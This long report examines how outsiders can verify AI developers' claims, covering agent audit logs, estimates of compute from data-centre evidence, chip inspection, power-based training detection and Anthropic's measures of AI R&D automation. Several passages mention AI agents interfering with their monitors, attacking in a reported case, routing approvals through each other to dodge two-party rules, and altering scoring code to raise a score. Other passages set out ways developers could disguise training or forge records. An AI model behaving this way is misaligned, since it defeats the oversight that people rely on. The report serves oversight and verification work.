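Even a genuine mismatch between logs may not prove that an agent hid something. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. A person might have used the same account to send the fourth. Zhao and colleagues would leave the case undecided and name the record that could settle it, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that sent the email. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats a tool call that appears in other logs but not in the agent's transcript as a possible sign of tampering.

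### Joining machine events to human approvals

A gateway cannot detect a missing waiver, because a human decision may not produce any network traffic. Ojewale and colleagues address this by linking decisions to the machine events that depend on them. Their design has three layers, which they call capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing tools send an event to the log when, for example, a training run starts, the software saves a checkpoint, or a model goes live. People enter approvals, waivers and formal statements through a separate form. Every event carries identifiers for the model, dataset or deployment it concerns. The store layer puts these events in one hash chain. In the use layer, an auditor filters the chain by identifier to get a timeline of a single model's technical events and the decisions people made about it.

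The shared identifiers also allow automatic checks. Larkfield could require an approval in the log before any release, so that a release without one would stand out. To catch tests that were waived without a log entry, it would also have to require a logged result or waiver for each promised round of tests.

Ojewale and colleagues built a prototype of parts of this design as a small open-source Python library. A developer can connect it to a training script with a few lines of code, and staff can record their decisions with typed commands. A checker recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. The researchers describe the extra work as modest but give no measurements of speed or storage.

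They also write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. That claim is too strong for the prototype, which gives no hashes to an outside party, so anyone who controls the file could cut off the last entries or rebuild the whole chain undetected. The wider design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, which a developer would need to convince others that its log is intact.

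A record of approval is also more convincing if the agent did not write it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a confirmation in the agent's own chat window from a separate server's permission, which names the exact recipient and attachment. In another invented case, an email has the confirmation but not the permission, which disproves the company's claim that every email met its approval policy. Neither record would show whether the approver understood what she was approving.

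### The cost of reliable logging

The cryptography takes very little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event with all their protections, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Their tests mostly used simulated actions on one machine, but a tool call that contacts another computer usually takes far longer than 48 microseconds.

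Making sure that an entry survives a crash makes a log much slower. Computers often hold new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, and a crash in that moment can erase the record of an action that has already happened. Beshane measured a log that could handle about 27,000 requests a second when it did not wait for the disk, but only about 242 when it did. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding more workers did not help, because the log had to write its entries one at a time to keep them in order.

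A 16-millisecond delay would barely slow a single agent. But 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in the OpenAI incident, would nearly reach the limit of 242 actions a second if each acted once every five seconds. Larkfield could divide the work among several logs, but that would make it harder to establish the order of events across them. It could also reserve the slower method for the most consequential actions, such as releases and changes to scoring code.

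A log can lose entries even when nothing crashes and nobody tampers with it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a log with several programs writing to it at the same time. The log lost 9.66 per cent of its entries with two writers, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight, without any warning. The same log was complete in the main tests, which ran one action at a time.

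Jing stopped the losses by letting only one program write at a time and waiting for the disk, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged entries without reporting it. An honest company could therefore have a badly incomplete log and not know it. An auditor should ask for a test under realistic load before treating missing entries as evidence of concealment.

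### Separating the recorder from the recorded

Under separation of duties, an old rule in accounting, whoever requests a payment should not also approve it. For logging, this means that neither a person nor an AI agent should be able to write directly to the log of their own actions or delete anything from it. Agents are included because some have interfered with the systems that monitor them. Yet *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. It recommends restricting who can write to the log and using storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

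Jing divides the work among four roles. One plans an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the log. The agent cannot write to the storage that holds the log and the rules. In *Agent Authenticator*, a separate program signs the records with a key that the agent never holds, and every action that needs a password or similar credential has to go through that program. Actions on the agent's own machine, such as editing a file, do not have to go through it. For these, the program records what the agent software reports and labels the entries as self-reported, so that readers know to trust them less.

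Two agents do not automatically count as two parties under a two-party approval rule. Jing quotes a warning that agents can get around the rule by routing approvals through each other. Two agents that run on the same model might also make the same misjudgement.

Larkfield's safety lead must be able to submit a waiver but does not need to edit the log. She can fill in a form, and a separate service can confirm her identity, add the time and a number, and append the entry. The log's administrator should not work for her or for the head of research. All of them still answer to the same chief executive, so even a well-organised company needs to lodge its hashes outside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job of protecting logs to deployers, the organisations that use agents. When a developer uses its own agents internally, it is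 also the deployer, so giving deployers this job provides no independence.

### Storage and deletion

Text takes up little space. If Larkfield's million transcripts a year averaged a million tokens each, at about four bytes per token, they would fit on a 4-terabyte hard drive. Checkpoints are far larger. One checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so five would fill the same drive. The log only has to include the 32-byte hash of each checkpoint. The hash can confirm that a file somebody produces later is the original, but it cannot restore a deleted file.

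Privacy is often a better reason to delete records than cost, because transcripts may contain customers' messages, employees' names and passwords. Removing an entry from a hash chain would look like tampering, so Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents, store them separately, and put only their hashes in the chain. Larkfield could then delete a customer's message and still have a valid chain.

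Destroying the encryption key also makes the message unreadable, including in any encrypted backups. In this design, the company would have to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because anyone who holds that key can recalculate the key for a single entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law.

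The remaining hash can itself reveal information because, as Beshane notes, hashing does not hide a value that has only a few possibilities. If an entry contained only a customer's name, someone with a list of all 10,000 customers could hash each name and look for the match. In Crosby and Wallach's alternative, the log's keeper deletes old entries under an agreed rule and can prove that it deleted no others.

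A company can also protect privacy by recording less. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's written reasoning out of the log, partly because it may contain private or proprietary material. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to record that reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. The Hugging Face case supports keeping it, since METR relied on the agents' reasoning to work out why they had attacked.

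A compromise would be to restrict access to the reasoning and delete it after a fixed period, subject to any legal minimum. The period would have to be longer than it takes to discover an incident. In the Australian Medicare case, the developer learned what had happened at least 44 days afterwards, so if it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, they would already have been gone.

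## How can an outsider check a reported compute total?

A compute total is easier to check from outside than a log of decisions, because computing leaves physical traces. A developer has to buy or rent chips, house them, power them and cool them. Outsiders can observe much of this without the developer's permission and use it to estimate how much compute the developer could have used. They need help from the developer or its suppliers to learn what the compute was for.

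### Estimates without cooperation

Suppose an analyst works out that Larkfield had 100,000 chips for 90 days while it trained its next model. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. At a utilisation of 40 per cent, the chips would have performed:

100,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is an upper bound only if Larkfield could not exceed 40 per cent of peak speed. At full peak speed, the figure would be 7.8 × 10²⁶.

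If Larkfield reports 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the new model, that figure is within the bound. But Larkfield could also have trained six such models, or one with six times the compute, without exceeding it. The bound limits only total compute, so an outsider can't use it to determine how Larkfield divided that total among training runs, experiments and customers.

A developer near a legal threshold has a reason to underreport its compute, but an upper bound can reveal only overreporting. The bound is more useful for showing that a developer stayed below the threshold. For example, 300 such chips running at peak speed with 16-bit numbers could not perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a developer with no other chips could not have reached the AI Act's threshold in that time.

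Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips in a data centre from public evidence. Large sites need cooling equipment that is hard to hide from satellites. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch's model, fitted to manufacturers' specifications, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch converts cooling capacity into the power available for computing, and compares the result with permits and company statements where it can. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing that power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers the type from estimates of what the owner had bought about three months earlier.

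An outsider can also check the total against a company's financial accounts. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $26 billion, with another $12 billion for construction and land. A company's capital spending includes sites that nobody has identified in satellite images. But it may also include equipment unrelated to AI, and a developer that rents its chips will not report buying them.

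Epoch AI currently covers 99 data centres. These are the five largest by compute, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed for 8-bit numbers). The last column uses the same 90 days and 40 per cent as above.

| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents | Compute in 90 days (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 9.1 |
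| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 6.3 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 5.0 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 4.7 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 4.7 |

In three months, Colossus 2 could supply about 240 times the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A site of this size could train a model far above any current threshold and still have most of its capacity left for other work. Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that a data centre does not necessarily serve just one training run or always operate at full capacity.

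Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 2, that means a range of 890 to 1,744 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It did notice that the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size.

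Estimates of compute are less certain than estimates of power because they also depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 6 November 2026 to the estimates for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the compute estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because Epoch had changed its view of which chips were inside.

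Sites also grow quickly. On 1 November, Epoch raised its estimate for Abilene by a third as new equipment came into use. An analyst who multiplied a site's December capacity by twelve months could greatly overstate its compute for the year.

The largest gap is in coverage. Epoch estimates that its database includes 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. If a developer also uses unknown sites, its compute could therefore exceed an upper bound based on the known ones.

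### What a cloud provider knows

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider. The Abilene site, for example, serves OpenAI but belongs to Oracle. The provider keeps its own record of which account had which chips and for how long, because it needs this to charge the customer. Larkfield's 100,000 chips would appear on the bill as 216 million GPU-hours. This number is probably accurate, since Larkfield would not want to pay for too many hours and the provider would not want to charge for too few.

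The bill does not show how many FLOP the chips performed. The 216 million GPU-hours amount to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50 per cent. Larkfield would also pay the same whether it used the chips to train a model or serve customers, or left them idle.

A compute provider may have usage data, such as power consumption or traffic between chips, that help show whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, which looks different from answering separate requests. But the provider cannot tell from such data how many parameters the model has or how many tokens it has processed. To find out, it would have to look inside the customer's work, which customers pay to keep private.

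If a developer rents from three providers, each provider's records cover only part of the total, so a regulator would have to combine them. An outsider may not know which providers to ask, since Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements for particular sites are often secret. If a developer owns its data centres, as Meta does, there are no provider records to check its total against. Sometimes the provider is a competitor. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, another AI developer.

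### Inspecting the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that would let inspectors find out what chips had been used for. Governments could use it to check companies or each other. Its three parts concern the chip, the data centre and the supply chain.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, and training changes that piece at every step. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly stop the work and copy the piece to the developer's storage. It would also keep a hash of the copy, a fingerprint that an inspector could later use to check the copy. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in other weights just before each one. In Shavit's calculations, a chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average.

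A fingerprint alone doesn't show how the weights were trained, so the developer also has to keep a training transcript, which records the run's settings, the order of its data, and regular checkpoints. At first, inspectors receive only hashes of this material. The developer later loads the originals into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have checked, with no outside connection. Software there retrains short stretches of the run to test whether the transcript leads to the fingerprinted weights. It can also calculate the run's total compute and compare it with the legal limit. The inspectors learn the results without seeing the data or the weights.

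The third part is a directory that records who owns each chip, from the factory onward. This is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips; Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and examine them at the data centre or a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for tampering. If a fingerprint did not match any declared run, the developer would have to explain it.

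### How many chips are enough?

Suppose 1,000 of Larkfield's 100,000 chips took part in an undeclared run, and each of them would show it. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, enough to exceed the AI Act's threshold. A chip chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of not being one of them. The probability that 300 random chips all miss the run is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

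The inspectors would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip that took part. The number of samples needed depends on the share of chips that took part, so 300 would also be enough if 10,000 chips out of a million had taken part. If only 0.1 per cent had, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples.

In practice, some of the chips will not have saved a fingerprint during the run. Leaving aside repeated rounds of inspection, Shavit's formula becomes:

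samples = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × w)

Here, p is the desired probability of detection, q is the share of chips that took part in the run, and w is the chance that such a chip saved a relevant fingerprint. If each chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average, w is 95 per cent for a 30-day run and 63 per cent for a ten-day run. Inspectors would then need 314 samples for the longer run and 473 for the shorter one.

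Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP with 90 per cent probability would take 771 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Faster chips require more inspections because a developer can do the same run with fewer of them.

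This arithmetic depends on a complete directory, since inspectors cannot choose a chip they don't know about. It also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random and that the developer cannot replace a chip or its records before the inspectors arrive. The firmware must work as intended, or inspectors must be able to detect tampering.

A fingerprint from early in a run also doesn't prove that the developer exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and inspectors who checked only one company would then have far fewer of the run's chips to find.

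Chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to distinguish training from that work in firmware. Until there is one, he would exempt some chips, and the scheme would not detect a training run on those. He also noted that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Epoch now estimates that Abilene alone has more than 300,000 recent NVIDIA chips, so this problem has grown.

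### Proving where the weights came from

The scheme also assumes that a developer cannot invent a convincing transcript. Larkfield might secretly train a model to break into computers and then, when an inspector found a fingerprint, produce the record of a harmless run that appeared to end in the same weights. Repeating the whole run to check the record would take as much compute as the original, and the result would be inconclusive because small differences in how the hardware calculates would make the new weights drift from the original ones.

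In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning to solve a similar problem, how a developer can show that a model is its own. As Shavit describes it, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second, and measures how far the result is from the saved weights. A small distance is acceptable because hardware noise can cause it. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed the original test.

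Shavit's version of the problem is harder than an ownership dispute, because the forger in a dispute has only the finished model, while Larkfield would have the true transcript and could alter it. Larkfield might also be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and data by lodging a hash of them before training, when they can't yet know what weights will result. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, where the data include the model's own attempts, which don't exist in advance. He also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret.

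In 2023, Choi and colleagues developed this into proof-of-training-data, which uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on. If the transcript lists certain documents just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict them better than it otherwise would. Checking this takes much less compute than repeating the training. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that such a test is poor at detecting additions, so a developer who trained on every declared document and also on a secret collection could still pass.

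Liu and Sharma's system records every training step as it happens. At each step, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes these into a chain. It also reruns randomly chosen steps to check that the declared data and training method produce the recorded result. An undeclared change would have to alter a great many weights to avoid showing up in the smaller set of numbers, and that would make it easier for the random checks to catch. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory.

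This is a large improvement on repeating the run, but Llama 3.1 405B has 200 times as many parameters. The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot alter or imitate it. They designed the system mainly to make academic results more trustworthy, and a company with a strong reason to cheat would probably attack the disguised program first.

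A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for this kind of trust. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so Larkfield could prove that a stated training method had produced its model without showing anyone the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes prototypes, including a system that lets an auditor later ask further questions about data the developer has committed to. These prototypes are still far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, about 40,000 times fewer than Llama has.

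All these methods check only runs that the developer has declared. Larkfield could have a flawless proof for one model and train another, undeclared model on different chips.

### Which methods are ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the July 2025 report that describes compute accounting, gives verifiers two tasks. They must confirm that the declared uses of compute are accurate and establish that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The report sets out six methods and argues that a full version of each could eventually do both.

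| Method | What verifiers would get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems, and some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total compute, to compare with the declared runs | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted clusters |
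| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Information the developer did not volunteer | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The last three could start with little preparation. Developers will probably be able to evade the first three until researchers make much more progress. The first row, which includes Shavit's scheme, is likely to take longest because manufacturers would have to design new chips and developers would have to install them. Most of the testing in 2026 has been of network taps and sensors, because they can be added to some existing equipment.

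The methods also differ in how they protect a company's secrets. Records from chips and taps would go through confidential analysis, so inspectors would learn whether a rule was broken but not how the model works. Both sides would examine the taps beforehand to make sure they collect nothing else. With power meters, the sensitive step is repeating parts of the declared runs, which would take place in a trusted cluster. Whistleblowers would report privately and only on agreed subjects. An intelligence agency doesn't ask the company's permission, so the company has no say in what the agency learns.

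### Tests in 2026

A power meter could help divide the total between training and answering customers, because the two use electricity in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. He recorded the permitted work, which was idling and answering requests, and fitted a detector to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, he hid 188 short episodes of training among permitted work. The detector found all of them, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

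The detector did not learn from examples of training, which helps because a verifier cannot anticipate every disguise. Kimpson cites two other tests from 2026 of detectors that did. Those detectors were right 97 to 98 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions, but they detected fewer than half of the cases under some unfamiliar disguises.

The weak point of Kimpson's method is that it records permitted work on the developer's own hardware. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no extra false alarms that might have alerted the verifier. It also still flagged undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and no one tried to adapt a disguise to the detector.

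In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in the power supply of a whole site, since nobody is likely to put a probe on each of 100,000 GPUs. About once a second during training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

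Drastically varying the amount of work in each step was the only one of the eight disguises they tried that worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, though the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a full day. Small training experiments suggested that a developer who used this disguise would need 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. But all the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. Neither study measures FLOP. A verifier could use the results to estimate how many of Larkfield's 216 million GPU-hours went on training, but would still have to assume a utilisation rate to convert those hours to FLOP.

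In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) instead propose monitoring the data that enters and leaves the data centre. Their device would hash all of this traffic and give the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later sample the hashes at random, as with chips, and require the developer to show, in a secure facility, that the original data came from declared work.

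The developer could try to smuggle data out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the device would alter both. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make an undeclared run harder to profit from, but wouldn't directly prevent one. Larkfield could still train a secret model and use it inside the same data centre, for example to design its next model, as long as nothing suspicious left the building.

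## Which measures do developers keep about themselves, and what do these measures decide?

If a developer uses its models mainly to design their successors, the best evidence is in its own records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which researchers mostly from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in March 2026, proposes 14 measures. They cover how much of the research and development (R&D) on AI is done by AI, how fast models are improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. Five of the measures need records that a developer could keep all year round:

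| Measure | Where the data come from | What a rise could mean | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the company's own staff and agents, as a share of the total | Labels on jobs sent to the chips and on internal chats | AI is doing more of the research | High |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Company accounts | Machines are replacing labour | Moderate |
| Researchers' time spent directing and checking AI | Software that classifies what is on the screen | People are moving from research to supervision | Low to moderate |
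| Attempts by AI to subvert the research | Monitoring of agents, with a report on each incident | The work needs closer oversight | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI-written work | Later checks of randomly chosen code and analyses | Oversight is falling behind | Moderate to high |

The last column gives GovAI's rating of how much disclosure could hurt the company. The division of compute is the most sensitive measure because competitors would learn from it how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it.

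This measure is also easy to misread. Larkfield's staff and agents used 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the year of its first account. If the agents did three times as much work the next year, on a model that needed a third of the compute per token, the figure would still be 0.9 × 10²⁵. A fall in customer demand would raise the internal share even if the research had not changed.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from press reports of OpenAI's spending, that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the R&D compute went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. A count that covers only final runs, like the Frontier Model Forum's, would therefore have left out most of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute that year.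 But an estimate based on spending cannot distinguish between different uses of R&D compute, such as failed experiments and research agents at work.

The share of R&D spending that goes on compute is easier to calculate, because companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes. Suppose Larkfield spends $600 million on compute for R&D, $300 million on salaries and $100 million on everything else. Compute's share is 60 per cent. If chip rental becomes 20 per cent more expensive, that share rises to 64 per cent, even though Larkfield has not replaced any staff with machines.

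Time tracking would show more directly what researchers do. GovAI suggests software that uses AI to sort their work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing a coding assistant and reviewing its output. Staff may object on privacy grounds, and hours are a poor measure of the attention given to each piece of work. If Larkfield's researchers spend twice as long on review while the agents produce four times as much, each piece gets half as much review time as before.

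### Counting misbehaviour and mistakes

For each subversion incident, GovAI would have the company record what the AI system tried to do, during which task, with how much autonomy, how people noticed, and how much damage it did or could have done. The company would also record whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions, which is the hardest of these to judge. For example, coding agent 7's change to Larkfield's scoring code would count as subversion only if the agent was trying to get a better score.

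Anthropic has published some figures of this kind. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. A slower system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

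These figures depend on how the monitors work as well as on what the agents do. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and an agent that evaded both systems appears in neither count. One flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, so the result also depends heavily on how well the automated review picks the worst cases.

Defects give a better idea than subversion of whether human review works. The company checks a random sample of AI-written work for errors and notes what kind of review each piece had received. Suppose Larkfield rechecks 1,000 code changes. Engineers had only skimmed 600 of them, and 30 of those (5 per cent) have defects. They had reviewed the other 400 closely, and 12 of those (3 per cent) have defects. Close review probably helps by more than two percentage points, because engineers tend to save it for the riskiest changes. If the defect rate for closely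 reviewed work rose from 3 to 6 per cent in a year, either the agents would be making more mistakes or the reviewers would be catching fewer.

Another of GovAI's measures would fit easily into an audit log. Whoever approves a training run or a release could record on the form whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or wrote a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Managers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

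GovAI recommends that companies use several measures together, since each can mislead alone, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive ones. It also warns that most of the measures are lagging indicators, which rise only after the automation has happened. A company that feared regulation could understate its figures, and few outsiders could dispute them.

### A quarter of the research

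On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the most ambitious measure so far, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research work on a scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

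Claude led 26 per cent of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3. None was at AL5. "Leads" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, since a person still sets the task and supervises it. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is stronger than the definition supports.

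Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. The company discloses this, but the models could misrate tasks because the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely somebody directed the work, which a chat record may not show. If the rater placed one in ten AL3 tasks at AL4 by mistake, that would add six or seven percentage points to the share that Claude leads. A constant bias could not explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, but a changing one could explain part of it, for instance if agents now write more of the records that the rater reads. People could check a random sample of the ratings, as with the automated reading of transcripts.

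Earlier measures also used Claude to judge Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a 76 per cent success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude model deciding whether each session had succeeded. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and had models suggest a next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for the best of April 2026. Anthropic notes that it chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so the test can show progress between models but not that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

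### Why the pace had not doubled

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for automated research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes it as compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In a September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling of that pace. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that month's card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

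This is compatible with the index, because the index measures the share of the work that AI does, while the threshold concerns how fast the models improve. Suppose a research project at Larkfield used to take 100 days. AI now does 26 days' worth of it in almost no time, helps people with 64 days' worth, and leaves 10 days' worth unchanged. If the help makes people 1.25 times as fast, the project takes 61 days and research runs at 1.6 times the old pace. If it makes them 1.5 times as fast, the project takes 53 days and research runs at 1.9 times the old pace. The index would be 26 per cent in both cases.

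Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that such an increase in code can come with a much smaller speed-up in research. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could at most double the speed, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. Researchers also wait for experiments to finish, and writing code faster doesn't give them more chips to run those experiments.

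Staff estimates are higher than either. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the small sample and the wording of the staff survey behind that conclusion.

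METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its own estimate on the results of the research. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who tracked only the released models would therefore have measured slower growth.

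METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If that share applies to the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The comparison may also overstate the recent models' progress, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers can't examine the attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

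*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic soon changed its answer. The company had written in its prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the whole company.

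So the decision rested on a judgement about the future and did not require any measurement to pass a fixed value that day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had earlier agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic could therefore differ by four months on when the threshold was crossed, despite having much the same data.

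### From a measurement to an action

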